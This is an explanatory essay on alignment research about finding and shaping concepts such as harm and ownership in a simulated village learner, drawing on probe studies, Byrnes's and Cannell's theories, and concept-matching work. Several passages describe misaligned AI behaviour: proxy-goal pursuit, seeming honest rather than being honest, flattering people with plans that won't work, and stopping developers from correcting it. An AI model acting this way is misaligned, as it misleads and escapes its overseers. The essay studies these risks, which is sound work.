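The researchers guessed that the agent might plan with two concepts that each apply to a single square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never". Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, the researchers could only fill them in after each game ended. The agent's network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. Linear probes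 that read only those 32 numbers predicted the labels far better than probes on the raw board. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before starting, the probes predicted its moves better, which suggests that it was refining a plan during those steps.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long one. Without intervention, it chose the short route. The researchers then added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the square where the long route began. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used directions from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

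| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied a lot, so a rate of 30% for the probes' directions would have been very weak evidence. The probes' directions had much higher rates, and success required the agent to complete the puzzle by the longer route, which a merely confused agent would be unlikely to do. This is good evidence that the agent had these concepts in the stronger sense of using them to choose its actions.

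### The cheese in the maze

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent that often used the top right corner as a proxy for the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the network of such an agent and found that it also represented the cheese, even though the agent's behavior might suggest that it had learned only the corner.

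The agent's network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese around, the high numbers in 11 of the channels followed it. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their numbers with those from a different maze, at a point where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The swap changed the agent's preferred move in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affected the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

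The researchers then raised one number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited number. But the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese had more effect than editing all 11 channels. The network must therefore also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

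This is encouraging for the village designers because the agent represented cheese even when it didn't pursue it, so a learner that steals may likewise represent ownership perfectly well. It is also worrying because the agent contained both the intended goal and the proxy, and which one it pursued depended on the maze. Predictions based on three distances, such as the agent's distance from the cheese, were right about its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". Designers who found only the cheese channels would not have known how much the corner still affected the agent's choices.

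### Editing what a world model predicts

A learner like Dreamer practises on imagined states, so the designers may want to edit what its world model predicts as well as what the actor does next. Zhang pushed IRIS's internal states along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. But Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, and larger pushes in almost any direction might have more effect, so this is weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent the ball's position. A stronger test would check whether the predicted ball moved to the position the edit specified.

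In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let three world models, including a version of Dreamer, predict several steps ahead without new observations, so that errors could build up. They then edited each model's internal state once and measured whether this made the predictions more accurate, not merely different, both immediately and over the next eight steps. They tried ten ways of calculating the edit, two of them based on probes. For comparison, they also copied in the internal values the model would have had if it had seen the real image.

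Copying improved the later predictions in all nine combinations of model and game, and beat the best calculated edit in eight. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, copying raised Dreamer's accuracy by 2.71 percentage points immediately and by an average of 1.24 points over the next eight steps. None of the ten calculated edits raised accuracy by more than 0.32 points on either measure.

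A direction that is good enough for reading a concept may not be good enough for changing it. The same direction worked for both in Sokoban, but the probe directions had little effect in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Copying requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used to correct a model in ordinary use. The village designers can still use it as a test, because they can create any scene they want to copy from in the simulator.

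### A probe for harm that reads health points

Of these studies, the one closest to the concept of harm is about an agent's own health. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent trained in Crafter. They changed only one thing in a scene and looked at the critic's forecast of reward. Adding water should raise the forecast most when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health, and it did so in 82.25% of the scenes. The result for food was similar.

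Tracking health could help the critic forecast reward, because the agent gained 0.1 points of reward for each unit its health rose and lost 0.1 for each unit it fell. But 69% of its games ended with the agent walking into lava, which killed it without any loss of reward. It was nearly always short of food, water or energy just before it did this, although its health was still full 57.2% of the time. Adding a penalty for death stopped this behaviour. The critic had therefore learned what made the agent's health rise and fall without treating death as bad. Designers who used its forecast to measure how well the agent was doing would often have counted walking into lava as an improvement.

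The village designers could make a similar mistake about other villagers. Suppose they fit a probe for "the learner is harming someone" to recordings of ordinary village life, in which nearly all harm comes from blows, and a villager's health points are falling in 95% of the harmful moments and 5% of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only falling health will then score 95% on a balanced test. It will pass the shuffled-label comparison and may easily beat the untrained network, since working out a villager's health from how she moves takes some learning. It could also pass an intervention test. Suppose the learner stops hitting villagers when their health is falling, because they tend to call for help. Pushing its state along *w* will then make it stop hitting, as the designers predicted.

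The way to expose the probe is to build scenes where health and harm come apart.

| Scene | Villager's health | Is the learner harming someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes hungry in a bad berry season | Falls | No |
| The learner pulls a thorn out of Ana's foot | Falls briefly | No |
| The learner shoves Ana clear of Ben's axe, and she is bruised | Falls | No, if no gentler rescue was possible |
| The learner feeds Ana a slow poison | Unchanged so far | Yes |
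| The learner shuts Ana in her hut for a day | Unchanged | Yes |
| Ana is ill, and the learner takes the herbs that would have cured her | Unchanged | Yes |

A probe that detects falling health gets all six wrong. This is more useful than getting half right, because a score well below chance shows that the probe has learned a specific competing concept, and the pattern of errors suggests which one.

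The designers might add these scenes to the data and fit the probe again. If the probe then gets them right, it may have found harm, or it may have found a mix of separate features, such as "falling health, or poison, or a closed door". To tell which, they can leave out one kind of scene, fit the probe to the other five, and test it on the kind they left out. A probe that has found only a mix of features will usually fail on a kind of harm that wasn't in the data.

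If no probe passes, the learner's world model may still be able to predict what would otherwise have happened and, by comparing that with what actually happens, identify who is being harmed. But *z* need not contain the result of that comparison, and a probe can find only what the network has already computed.

### From the rules of a game to ownership

All the concepts researchers found in these studies come from the rules or layout of a game. Check has an exact definition, a piece of cheese has a location, and the Sokoban agent's future moves are recorded, so the researchers could label thousands of situations automatically and correctly. No program like Stockfish exists for labeling harm. The agents also needed these concepts to win, while the village learner may gain nothing by knowing whether Ana is unhappy. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that training can produce human concepts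 without human data, but only where those concepts help with the task.

Ownership is also difficult to find because it depends on history. The best evidence on whether an agent's network encodes history comes from agents that learned to play capture the flag, a team game in a three-dimensional world, from images and game points alone. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) probed these agents for the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" The agents' internal states encoded facts about the past particularly well. The researchers also found a single neuron that was active if and only if a teammate was holding the flag.

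A player in this game can hold a flag without owning it, since players score by carrying off the other team's flag. But each flag belongs to the same team throughout, so an agent never has to work out that a flag has changed owner. The screen also displays the flag's status, so a probe for "Do I have the flag?" might only be detecting that display. The study shows that an agent without language can represent who has something and remember useful events. It doesn't show that an agent can represent a right that passes from one villager to another.

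The village designers could test for that with one of their pairs of runs, in which Ana gives Ben an axe in one run and lends it to him in the other. By noon the next day, they use the simulator to put every villager and tool in the same place in both runs. The two images are then identical, so a probe on the raw image can do no better than chance, and any probe that tells the runs apart must be using the learner's memory. They can then copy the learner's memory from the loan run into the gift run and have Ana pick up the axe. The learner's world model should stop predicting that Ben will object.

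Even with this result, the learner might only be remembering which axes are dangerous to take. To rule that out, the designers would have to repeat the test with an owner who never chases anyone but whose axes the other villagers still leave alone.

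## How innate drives find learned concepts, and what designers might copy

The village designers' problem has a biological counterpart. A gosling follows its mother, a toddler shrinks from a stranger, and an adult blushes because a colleague seems to think she is stupid. Genes build the circuits that produce these reactions, but the reactions depend on concepts that the animal learns after birth. Genes can't specify which neurons will represent a particular colleague, because that depends on the individual's experience.

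Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, analyses the problem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts from scratch and builds a world model from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that produce rewards and reflexes.

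Suppose Rita says something about politics that implies her listener is stupid. The listener understands the remark through learned concepts such as Rita and politics, and that understanding somehow has to set off an innate reaction in the steering part. Learning alone doesn't explain this connection, because learning needs a signal that marks right and wrong answers, and something has to produce that signal.

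Byrnes admits that one could avoid the puzzle by denying that the cortex learns from scratch. If genes supplied ready-made concepts of mother and rival, they could also wire in reactions to them. That wouldn't help the village designers, because their learner's network starts with random weights.

### A crude detector that trains a better one

Byrnes's simplest example is imprinting. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, nearly always its mother, and then follows it around. A gosling without a mother may fix on another animal, a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests this mechanism:

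1. A simple image processor in the steering part responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother.
2. During the critical hours, each response sends a training signal to a predictor, a small circuit that takes its input from what the gosling is seeing. The predictor adjusts its connections until the object in view produces a high output.
3. After the critical hours the training signal stops for good, so the predictor goes on responding to the object it learned.
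4. The predictor's output travels along a fixed route back to the steering part, which rewards the gosling for looking at the object, being near it and planning to get near it.

The genes have to build the image processor and the fixed route, but they never have to locate "mother" in the world model.

The innate detectors can be very crude. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes describes evidence that people are born with a face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A similar circuit in mice, which helps them notice birds of prey, responds to a dark blob growing in the upper part of their field of view.

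In his sketch of a young child's fear of strangers, the predictor can override the detector. The child's brainstem detects an unfamiliar adult nearby and triggers fear by default, and the predictor learns to predict fear when that person appears. If the stranger stays, plays and does nothing bad, the fear fades and the predictor learns to predict a good time. At the next meeting, this prediction keeps the fear from starting. The child now treats this person as a friend, although nothing in the brainstem represents friendship.

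An essay in the magazine Asterisk calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" but lists findings that fit parts of it. In young songbirds, for instance, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older bird's song. The young bird has to memorise that song first, so a reward signal can depend on something learned.

The essay also describes a computational model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. The model's infant starts with a detector for one thing setting another in motion, and uses it to learn what hands look like. It can then learn where people are looking, because eyes tend to point towards hands. If this is right, a learner can use a crude detector to learn one concept, then use that concept to learn another. The village designers might likewise begin with "moves an axe" and build up to something closer to "uses an axe".

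### Experiments with newly hatched chicks

Byrnes says he hasn't read the imprinting research deeply, so it is a fairly independent check on his sketch. Chicks suit imprinting experiments because researchers can hatch them in the dark and control everything the chicks see.

In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed newly hatched chicks patterns of moving dots. The chicks preferred to approach dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen, although they had never seen an animal. But dots that moved like a cat also attracted them. Byrnes has this kind of crude detector in mind. Its lack of precision does little harm because the first animal a chick sees is usually a hen.

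Gabriel Horn's group in Cambridge found in the 1980s that damage to a small region of the forebrain weakened chicks' learned preference for an artificial object, such as a red box. Chicks trained with a stuffed hen still preferred the hen after the same damage. In a 2013 study, Justin Wood raised chicks for their first week with a single virtual object, shown from only a 60-degree range of angles. The chicks could recognise it from many new angles, so they had learned more than a set of images.

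These results support the idea that chicks have both a crude innate preference and a more flexible learned one. They don't show that the innate detector trains the learned predictor, which is the step that matters most to the designers. The chicks with brain damage still approached a hen, so the innate preference can guide behaviour by itself. One reader of Byrnes's post recalled studies, the early ones by Eckhard Hess, in which young birds became more attached to an object the more they had run after it. The four steps don't explain why running after an object would strengthen the attachment.

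### Feeling something of another's pain

A detector that responds to shapes or movements could help the learner recognise a villager, but harm also depends on how things are going for her. To explain how a brain could track this, Byrnes proposes what he calls transient empathetic simulation. A person's brain learns to predict which situations call for a cringe, such as being punched in the stomach. Watching someone else get punched produces a different but overlapping pattern of activity in the world model, so the cringe predictor responds weakly. This response gives the steering part a signal about another person's feelings in a form it can use.

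Suppose that, in the village, a predictor outputs 1 when someone strikes the learner and 0.3 when someone strikes Ana. The designers could attach a penalty to weak responses while another villager is in view, without finding the pattern for "Ana is hurt".

Byrnes points out two difficulties. First, the weak response might come from the learner imagining a blow to itself, perhaps because it is thinking of starting a fight. To distinguish the two cases, he suggests adding a predictor that learns to recognise when the learner is attending to someone else. Second, ordinary training would remove the response. Each time someone strikes Ana and the learner loses nothing, the predictor's 0.3 counts as an error, and training pushes it towards 0. Byrnes would withhold this correction whenever the signal concerns another person, so designers would have to build that exception into the training.

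The signal doesn't by itself make a learner kind. Byrnes thinks it also contributes to envy and schadenfreude, and he distinguishes it from ordinary empathy, in which a person's own feelings come to match someone else's. A learner that competes with Ben for berries could come to enjoy his injuries unless the designers fixed the sign of its reaction. The signal also covers only harms that the learner can suffer. If poison doesn't affect the learner, it has no state for being poisoned that Ana's poisoning could partly activate.

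Byrnes has little evidence for this. It seems right to him on introspection, he thinks such signals would arise automatically if the rest of his model is correct, and he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That last reason is weak support for a theory about a brain region that few people study.

### Matching by correlation

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell offers a closely related hypothesis, which he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An old, innate circuit computes a rough version of a concept, and a new circuit in the learning part of the brain eventually learns a better one. The two tend to be active at the same times, so the brain can use the correlation to find the new circuit and connect it to the old one. Behaviour that depended on the rough version then benefits from everything the new circuit learns later. If an animal's early surroundings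 are too unusual, the match goes wrong, which is how Cannell explains imprinting on the wrong object.

Byrnes considers the idea "very much on the right track". His version differs slightly, because it trains a predictor that can combine many inputs, whereas Cannell describes finding a circuit that already exists.

The old circuit can be inaccurate as long as it correlates better with its target than with anything else in the learning part. This condition is easier to meet for faces than for harm. For example, if a detector for flinching had a correlation of 0.6 with the learner's concept of harm and 0.7 with its concept of a sudden touch (made-up figures), the matching would attach the penalty to sudden touch.

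Cannell thinks AI developers could improve on evolution by reusing learned circuits. They would raise some agents in a simulation, search their networks for the circuit that represents how well others are doing, and give only that circuit to later agents as an innate detector. Evolution couldn't do this because animals can't copy learned circuits into their offspring.

The village designers could try it with two learners. They would use probes and interventions to find the first learner's representation of harm, then run the resulting detector on the second learner's observations and train a predictor to match its output. The detector should be far better than one that responds to blobs. But the designers still have to find harm in the first learner, and if they find its representation of falling health instead, every later learner will start with that mistake.

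Cannell thinks an agent could aim to increase other agents' empowerment, roughly their ability to bring about whatever they might want in future, without needing a detailed model of their values. Under this aim, shutting Ana in her hut would count against the learner even if she didn't mind at the time. The aim would be worse at accounting for a brief pain that left all her options open. Cannell mentions an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which agents learned to help others by widening their options. The environments were simple, though, and the agents had no complex learned world model to search, so they didn't face the main difficulty.

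Timing is another problem with his proposal. His agents begin by pursuing their own empowerment and shift towards empowering other agents as their models of those agents improve. If the shift comes too early, the agents may not yet understand others well enough to help them, and if it comes too late, they may already be powerful and selfish.

### A harm detector for the village

To try the basic scheme, the designers could write a detector *D* that responds when the learner touches a villager and she flinches within two seconds. They would train a predictor *q*(*z*) to forecast from the learner's internal state *z* whether *D* will respond, and change the reward to *r* − λ*q*(*z*). They would hope that *q* learns to use the learner's own, richer concept of harm and so detects harm better than *D* does.

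Whether it does depends on the kind of mistakes *D* makes. Suppose the learner touches villagers 1,000 times and harms them in 100 of those touches. *D* responds to 70 of the harmful touches and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. If the mistakes are random, a predictor trained well on *D*'s responses will output the chance of an alarm, which is 0.7 for harmful touches and 0.1 for harmless ones. The designers can then set a threshold at 0.4 and classify every touch correctly.

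Now suppose the false alarms all come from play-fights, and the 30 harmful touches that *D* misses all involve villagers too ill to flinch. The learner can recognise both kinds of situation, so the predictor will output 1 for play-fights and 0 for hurting the sick. It will copy the detector's mistakes, just as it would copy those of a badly written owner tag. This case is probably more realistic, because the mistakes of a fixed program like *D* follow patterns. The designers might do better by stopping the training early or giving the predictor fewer inputs, so that it can't learn all the exceptions.

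| Scene | Does *D* respond? | Type of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The learner startles Ana with a friendly tap | Yes | False positive |
| The learner bumps a scarecrow, which bends in the middle | Yes, if *D* takes it for a villager | False positive |
| The learner strikes a villager whose unusual shape *D* doesn't recognise | No | False negative |
| The learner strikes Ben while he is too ill to move | No | False negative |
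| The learner spoils Ana's food store while she is out | No | False negative |

The scarecrow and the unusual villager are mistakes about who can suffer harm. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes treats such mistakes as a main way his approach could fail. An agent might care about teddy bears and spend resources on them that people need, or it might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. He thinks people have innate detectors for faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch that reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, and that individuals and cultures differ about cases in between, such as flies. He also thinks motivation affects who gets sympathy, because people can avoid an unpleasant feeling by not sympathizing with someone. A learner with a penalty on *q* might similarly avoid looking at villagers it has hurt.

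The designers also have to decide when to stop training the predictor, and Byrnes finds both options unattractive. If training continues, the learner may discover that *D* can't detect a flinch in the dark. When the learner hits villagers at night, *D* doesn't respond, and the predictor learns to treat those blows as harmless. If training stops, the predictor keeps its old connections while the rest of the network keeps changing, so its inputs may come to represent something else. Byrnes leans towards continuing to train, mostly because humans already live with that option.

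A reader had raised the second half of this problem about imprinting, arguing that the predictor has to keep up as the learned representations change. Byrnes considered having the predictor train itself toward 100% confidence whenever it was more than 95% confident that the mother was in view. He thought this might keep it responding to the real mother, or might gradually make it respond to patterns in noise. He suspected the problem might not arise for a goose, since another mechanism could take over as it grew up.

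### Raising the value of a concept directly

In 2023, Byrnes described a more direct plan that needs no innate detector. He compared it to hearing from someone you greatly admire that the moon is wonderful. You start to value the moon, and the thought of anything involving it, such as moon-themed trading cards or a trip there, becomes more attractive. In his simple model, the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts.

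Byrnes proposed doing the same to an artificial agent with the concept "human flourishing". The agent would already have learned the concept from a great deal of human language. Its developers would show it videos, record which parts of its network were active when someone said the words, and give that pattern a very high value. They might set the value of everything else to zero. Byrnes called this the least bad plan he knew, and said he had no idea whether it would lead to a good future.

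In an agent like Dreamer, the designers could make this change in the critic's value estimates. But the critic keeps learning from the actual rewards, so further training would remove the added value unless the designers also changed the reward or stopped the critic from learning.

The plan also needs a substitute for spoken words, since the agent has never heard any. The village designers could use events that the simulator records. For harm, they might take the learner's average internal state when a villager flinches and subtract its average state at similar moments without a flinch. The difference would be a candidate for the concept. They could also take the learner's states from times when it was struck itself, and look for the part that reappears when somebody else is struck.

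Byrnes raised an objection that applies to all these cues. A pattern that is active when someone says "human flourishing" may represent a person saying those words, or saying them in a video. A pattern that is active when Ana flinches may represent only the flinching. He proposed further work to check when the pattern is active and what it connects to. The designers could also combine cues that have little in common, such as a flinch, a limp the next morning, and Ana's refusal to trade with Ben after he hits her. A pattern that appears with all three is less likely to represent any one of them, though it could still represent conflict rather than harm.

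Some concepts can't be flagged from outside, even with excellent cues. Byrnes chose human flourishing over "I am being helpful" because an agent can observe other people flourishing, but developers could identify sincere helpfulness only while the agent was being sincerely helpful. The agent's actions don't reveal whether it is sincere or has some other purpose. Similarly, the village simulator can record that the learner left Ana's axe alone, but not whether it did so out of respect for her claim or to win her trust and take more later. "Ben is harming Ana" is therefore a safer concept to flag than "I am refraining from harm for the right reason".

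Byrnes had further doubts about what would happen after the change. An agent that valued only human flourishing might neglect to recharge its battery. If it learned to value recharging because that helped people flourish, it might in time put recharging first. The developers would also have to act after the agent had learned the concept but before it was able and willing to stop them. (What happens when a concept splits as the agent learns more is a separate problem.)

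### What Byrnes thought could be installed in 2026

By 2026, Byrnes was looking mainly to human social drives for a solution. He would copy the drives that reward an agent for believing that someone is feeling pleasure, penalize it for believing that someone is suffering, and reward it for believing that someone thinks well of it. He would leave out the versions that make people enjoy their enemies' pain or pick fights with them. But he worries that an agent lacking an emotion could be unable to simulate it in others.

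He still had no method for giving an agent a complicated goal described in ordinary language, such as what people would want if they knew more. He thought developers might be able to install a target if it is a single basic concept, is concrete, comes with an immediate signal of right and wrong, or concerns people's feelings. By these standards, a villager's pain is a fairly good target. Ownership is much worse, because it depends on history and the learner can take an axe without anyone feeling anything.

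Even the good target has dangers, since an agent that cared only about pleasant feelings might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that the desire for approval would restrain such an agent, since it can grow into pride in being honest and helpful. But he expects an agent to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because seeming honest directly affects how people react. His favourite plan is therefore to build an agent that hates being confused, enjoys understanding things, and takes pride in telling people what it has worked out. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the others are worse. The agent would also need language, so the plan is no use for the village.

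He considers three ways to give an agent concepts of human emotions that its reward system can use. The agent could have similar emotions and learn to recognise them in itself, developers could find the concepts in an agent that had watched people a great deal, or they could write the concepts by hand. He leans towards finding them in the agent's network and doubts that writing them by hand makes sense, because most of the work is connecting each concept to sights, sounds and situations. The village designers have the same choices, although their learner could get its emotion concepts only from watching the villagers or from its own experience.

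A reader of Byrnes's notes argued that developers could avoid having to choose the right values by making an AI sufficiently averse to risk. Such an AI would accept a small, certain payment rather than gamble on a rebellion, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that people ask for advice on stopping a rogue superintelligence. If it cares so much about a sure $500 today that it won't rebel, it also has a reason to earn the $500 by flattering people with a plan that sounds good but won't work. In his example a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so honest advice is better for the AI only if the advice has more than a 50% chance of working. The reader disputed these figures and argued that a cautious AI would settle for reducing the danger. But caution wouldn't make the village learner care about Ana, and the learner would leave her alone only while hitting her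 seemed risky.

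## Matching whole systems of concepts, and adding language later

Probes, contrast cases and innate detectors deal with one concept at a time. The village designers could also use the relations between concepts. People think of injury and theft as close to harm, and of help as different. If four patterns in the learner's network are related in the same way, the designers may be able to match each pattern to its concept without labelling any scenes. They could also let the learner develop without language and teach it one later, which would give it definitions and contrasts for thousands of concepts.

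### Lining up two similarity tables

Suppose people rate how similar four concepts are, from 0 to 1, and give these made-up answers:

| | Injury | Theft | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Injury | – | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Theft | – | – | 0.1 |

The designers also need candidate concepts from the learner. They could group its similar internal states into clusters and average the states in each one. Suppose this gives four patterns, *P*, *Q*, *R* and *S*. Each pattern is a list of numbers, so the designers can compute the similarity of each pair with a fixed formula, such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

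An assignment π pairs each human concept *i* with one of the patterns, π(*i*). Its error is

*E*(π) = Σ (*H*(*i*, *j*) − *L*(π(*i*), π(*j*)))²,

where *H* is the similarity in people's table, *L* is the similarity in the learner's, and the sum counts each pair of concepts once. With four concepts there are 4! = 24 assignments, so the designers can try them all and keep the one with the smallest error.

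If the learner's table contains the same numbers, with *P*, *Q*, *R* and *S* in place of harm, injury, theft and help, the correct assignment has an error of 0. Exchanging harm and help raises the error to 1.44, so the method can distinguish them. But exchanging injury and theft leaves the error at 0, because both have a similarity of 0.7 to harm and 0.1 to help, so it is impossible to tell from the tables alone whether *Q* or *R* is theft.

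Real measurements are never this tidy, so a computer will nearly always find a single best assignment, which hides the problem. Suppose people rate theft as very slightly closer to harm than injury is, but the learner's patterns happen to put injury slightly closer. The best assignment will then swap the two concepts, and its matching error will still be tiny.

Mixing up injury and theft might be tolerable, since the designers want to prevent both. Mixing up opposites would be much worse. Suppose help is associated with friends as strongly as harm is with enemies (0.8), and help is associated with enemies as strongly as harm is with friends (0.2). Swapping help with harm and friend with enemy at the same time would then leave every number unchanged, so a penalty meant for harm could end up on help.

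Adding concepts can break a symmetry. Pain is much closer to injury than to theft, so including it would separate *Q* from *R*, provided the learner also has a pattern for pain.

### Tests on words, pictures and sounds

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) looked for shared structure of this kind in real data. They built one system of concepts each from web text, about 9 million labelled images and about 2 million short sound clips, based on which concepts tended to occur together. They knew the right assignment, so they could introduce a known number of mistakes and see how well the two similarity tables then agreed.

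With many concepts, more accurate assignments reliably gave better agreement. For text and images, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, rising to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Each concept's position becomes more distinctive as the system grows. Matching therefore benefits from more concepts, whereas teaching by labelled examples takes more work with each one added.

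Some mistakes are hard to detect, though, because they barely change the agreement. Exchanging two concepts from different groups, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31% on average, while exchanging two from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered it by only 0.16%. The method is therefore worst at detecting the mistakes that matter most to the village designers, who need to distinguish similar concepts such as lending and giving.

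Roads and Love found that a third source of information helps match concept systems when there are few concepts. With 10 concepts, adding sound to text and images raised the matching score from 0.50 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 means every wrong assignment beats the right one and 1 means none does. Choosing the words that children learn earliest also helped, which suggests that designers should start with a set of distinctive concepts.

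They left open how to find the right assignment without knowing it in advance. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to do this for pictures and words. Ten everyday categories have 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. The best vision model matched 80% of the categories correctly on one set of images and 100% on another, compared with 10% by chance. The results depended heavily on the search method. In one comparison, the assignment with the best agreement was always completely right, but two methods never found it. These methods settled on assignments with much worse agreement and matched only 33.5% and 38% of the categories correctly.

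These results relied on images that people had already sorted into categories, and the researchers averaged the model's output over each category. When software grouped the images instead, accuracy was 51.1% at best. Matching also worked on some larger sets of categories, but the researchers had used the correct pairs to pick sets on which the models agreed well. The village designers would have neither sorted states nor correct pairs. Schnaus and colleagues name symmetry as a limit, along with abstract concepts such as freedom of speech, which may have no counterpart in pictures.

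### Translating without any pairs

The matching so far assumes both sides have the same short list of concepts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model gives to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models' embeddings of the same sentence usually look unrelated. Jha and colleagues trained a program called vec2vec to translate between them, using a million embeddings from each model, with no passage appearing on both sides.

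Training pushes the translator to meet three conditions. A second network, trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to do so. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original. Texts whose embeddings were similar before translation should still have similar embeddings afterwards.

To test a translation, the researchers checked whether it landed closest to the right embedding out of 8,192. Across all 20 combinations of five text models, it did so 82% to 100% of the time, even though nothing in training indicated that any two embeddings had the same meaning.

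The method was less reliable on data unlike its training data, which came from Wikipedia. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the models. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, succeeded 72% of the time in the best case and hardly ever in the worst. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, cutting the data from one model to 50,000 embeddings reduced accuracy only to 81%, but cutting it to 10,000 reduced accuracy to 1%.

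The village designers could easily record a million of the learner's internal states. For the human side, they could embed a million written descriptions of village life. But the learner spends most of its day walking and eating, while people mainly write down what they find worth mentioning, such as fights and gifts. Vec2vec relies on the two collections having similar shapes, so a difference in how often events appear in each could distort the translation.

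### Do separately trained networks converge?

Structural matching would work much better if all capable networks ended up with similar concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from.

They tested it on 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found the 10 other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the 10 other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. It was well above chance and tended to be higher for better language models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that vision and language models converge, even on subtle distinctions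 that match human judgements.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision models and language models agree mostly at a coarse level. Both represent fine distinctions, but they organise them differently. With only 1,024 images to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, and a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well under the same test, so the size of the collection cannot explain the fall.

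They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. With clean, detailed captions, better language models again matched a vision model more closely, with a correlation of 0.66 between closeness of match and scores on a general knowledge test. Even then, the overlap between vision and language models was a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind.

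*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers an explanation of when convergence should happen. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting their representation of one view of something from their representation of another view. According to the paper's theorem, two JEPAs learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs up the same states of that world. The village learner pairs each moment with what its own actions bring about, and a language model pairs words with the words around them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that these two will learn the same representation.

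Human-made data could explain much of the agreement in all of these studies. The language models learned from text that people wrote. Some of the vision models learned without labels, but from photographs that people chose to take, usually of things that have names. Roads and Love's text came from the web, and people or software had labelled most of their images and sounds with human categories. They found surprisingly good agreement using a network that had learned from pixels alone, but its pictures came from ImageNet, which is organised by human categories.

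A learner that has only ever seen its village has not learned from human data. Its physical world is somewhat like ours, so "axe" and "berry" may well stand out for it too. But sharing concepts like these with people would not help it much in telling a loan from a gift. Even the vision and language models, which both learned from human data, diverge on fine distinctions.

### Putnam and Newman on structure alone

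The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a general argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that structure cannot fix what words refer to. In the village, let *p* be a function that exchanges Ana with her axe and leaves everything else alone. Reinterpret the language in two steps:

1. Each name now refers to *p*(*x*), where *x* is what it used to refer to.
2. Each relation now holds between *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) exactly when it used to hold between *x* and *y*.

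"Ana" now refers to the axe, "the axe" refers to Ana, and "owns" refers to a relation that holds between the axe and Ana. "Ana owns the axe" is still true, and every other sentence is also as true or false as it was before. So even a complete list of true sentences would not settle what the words refer to.

Injury and theft were interchangeable only because their similarities happened to match. Putnam's argument doesn't depend on that coincidence, because he reinterprets the relations along with the things.

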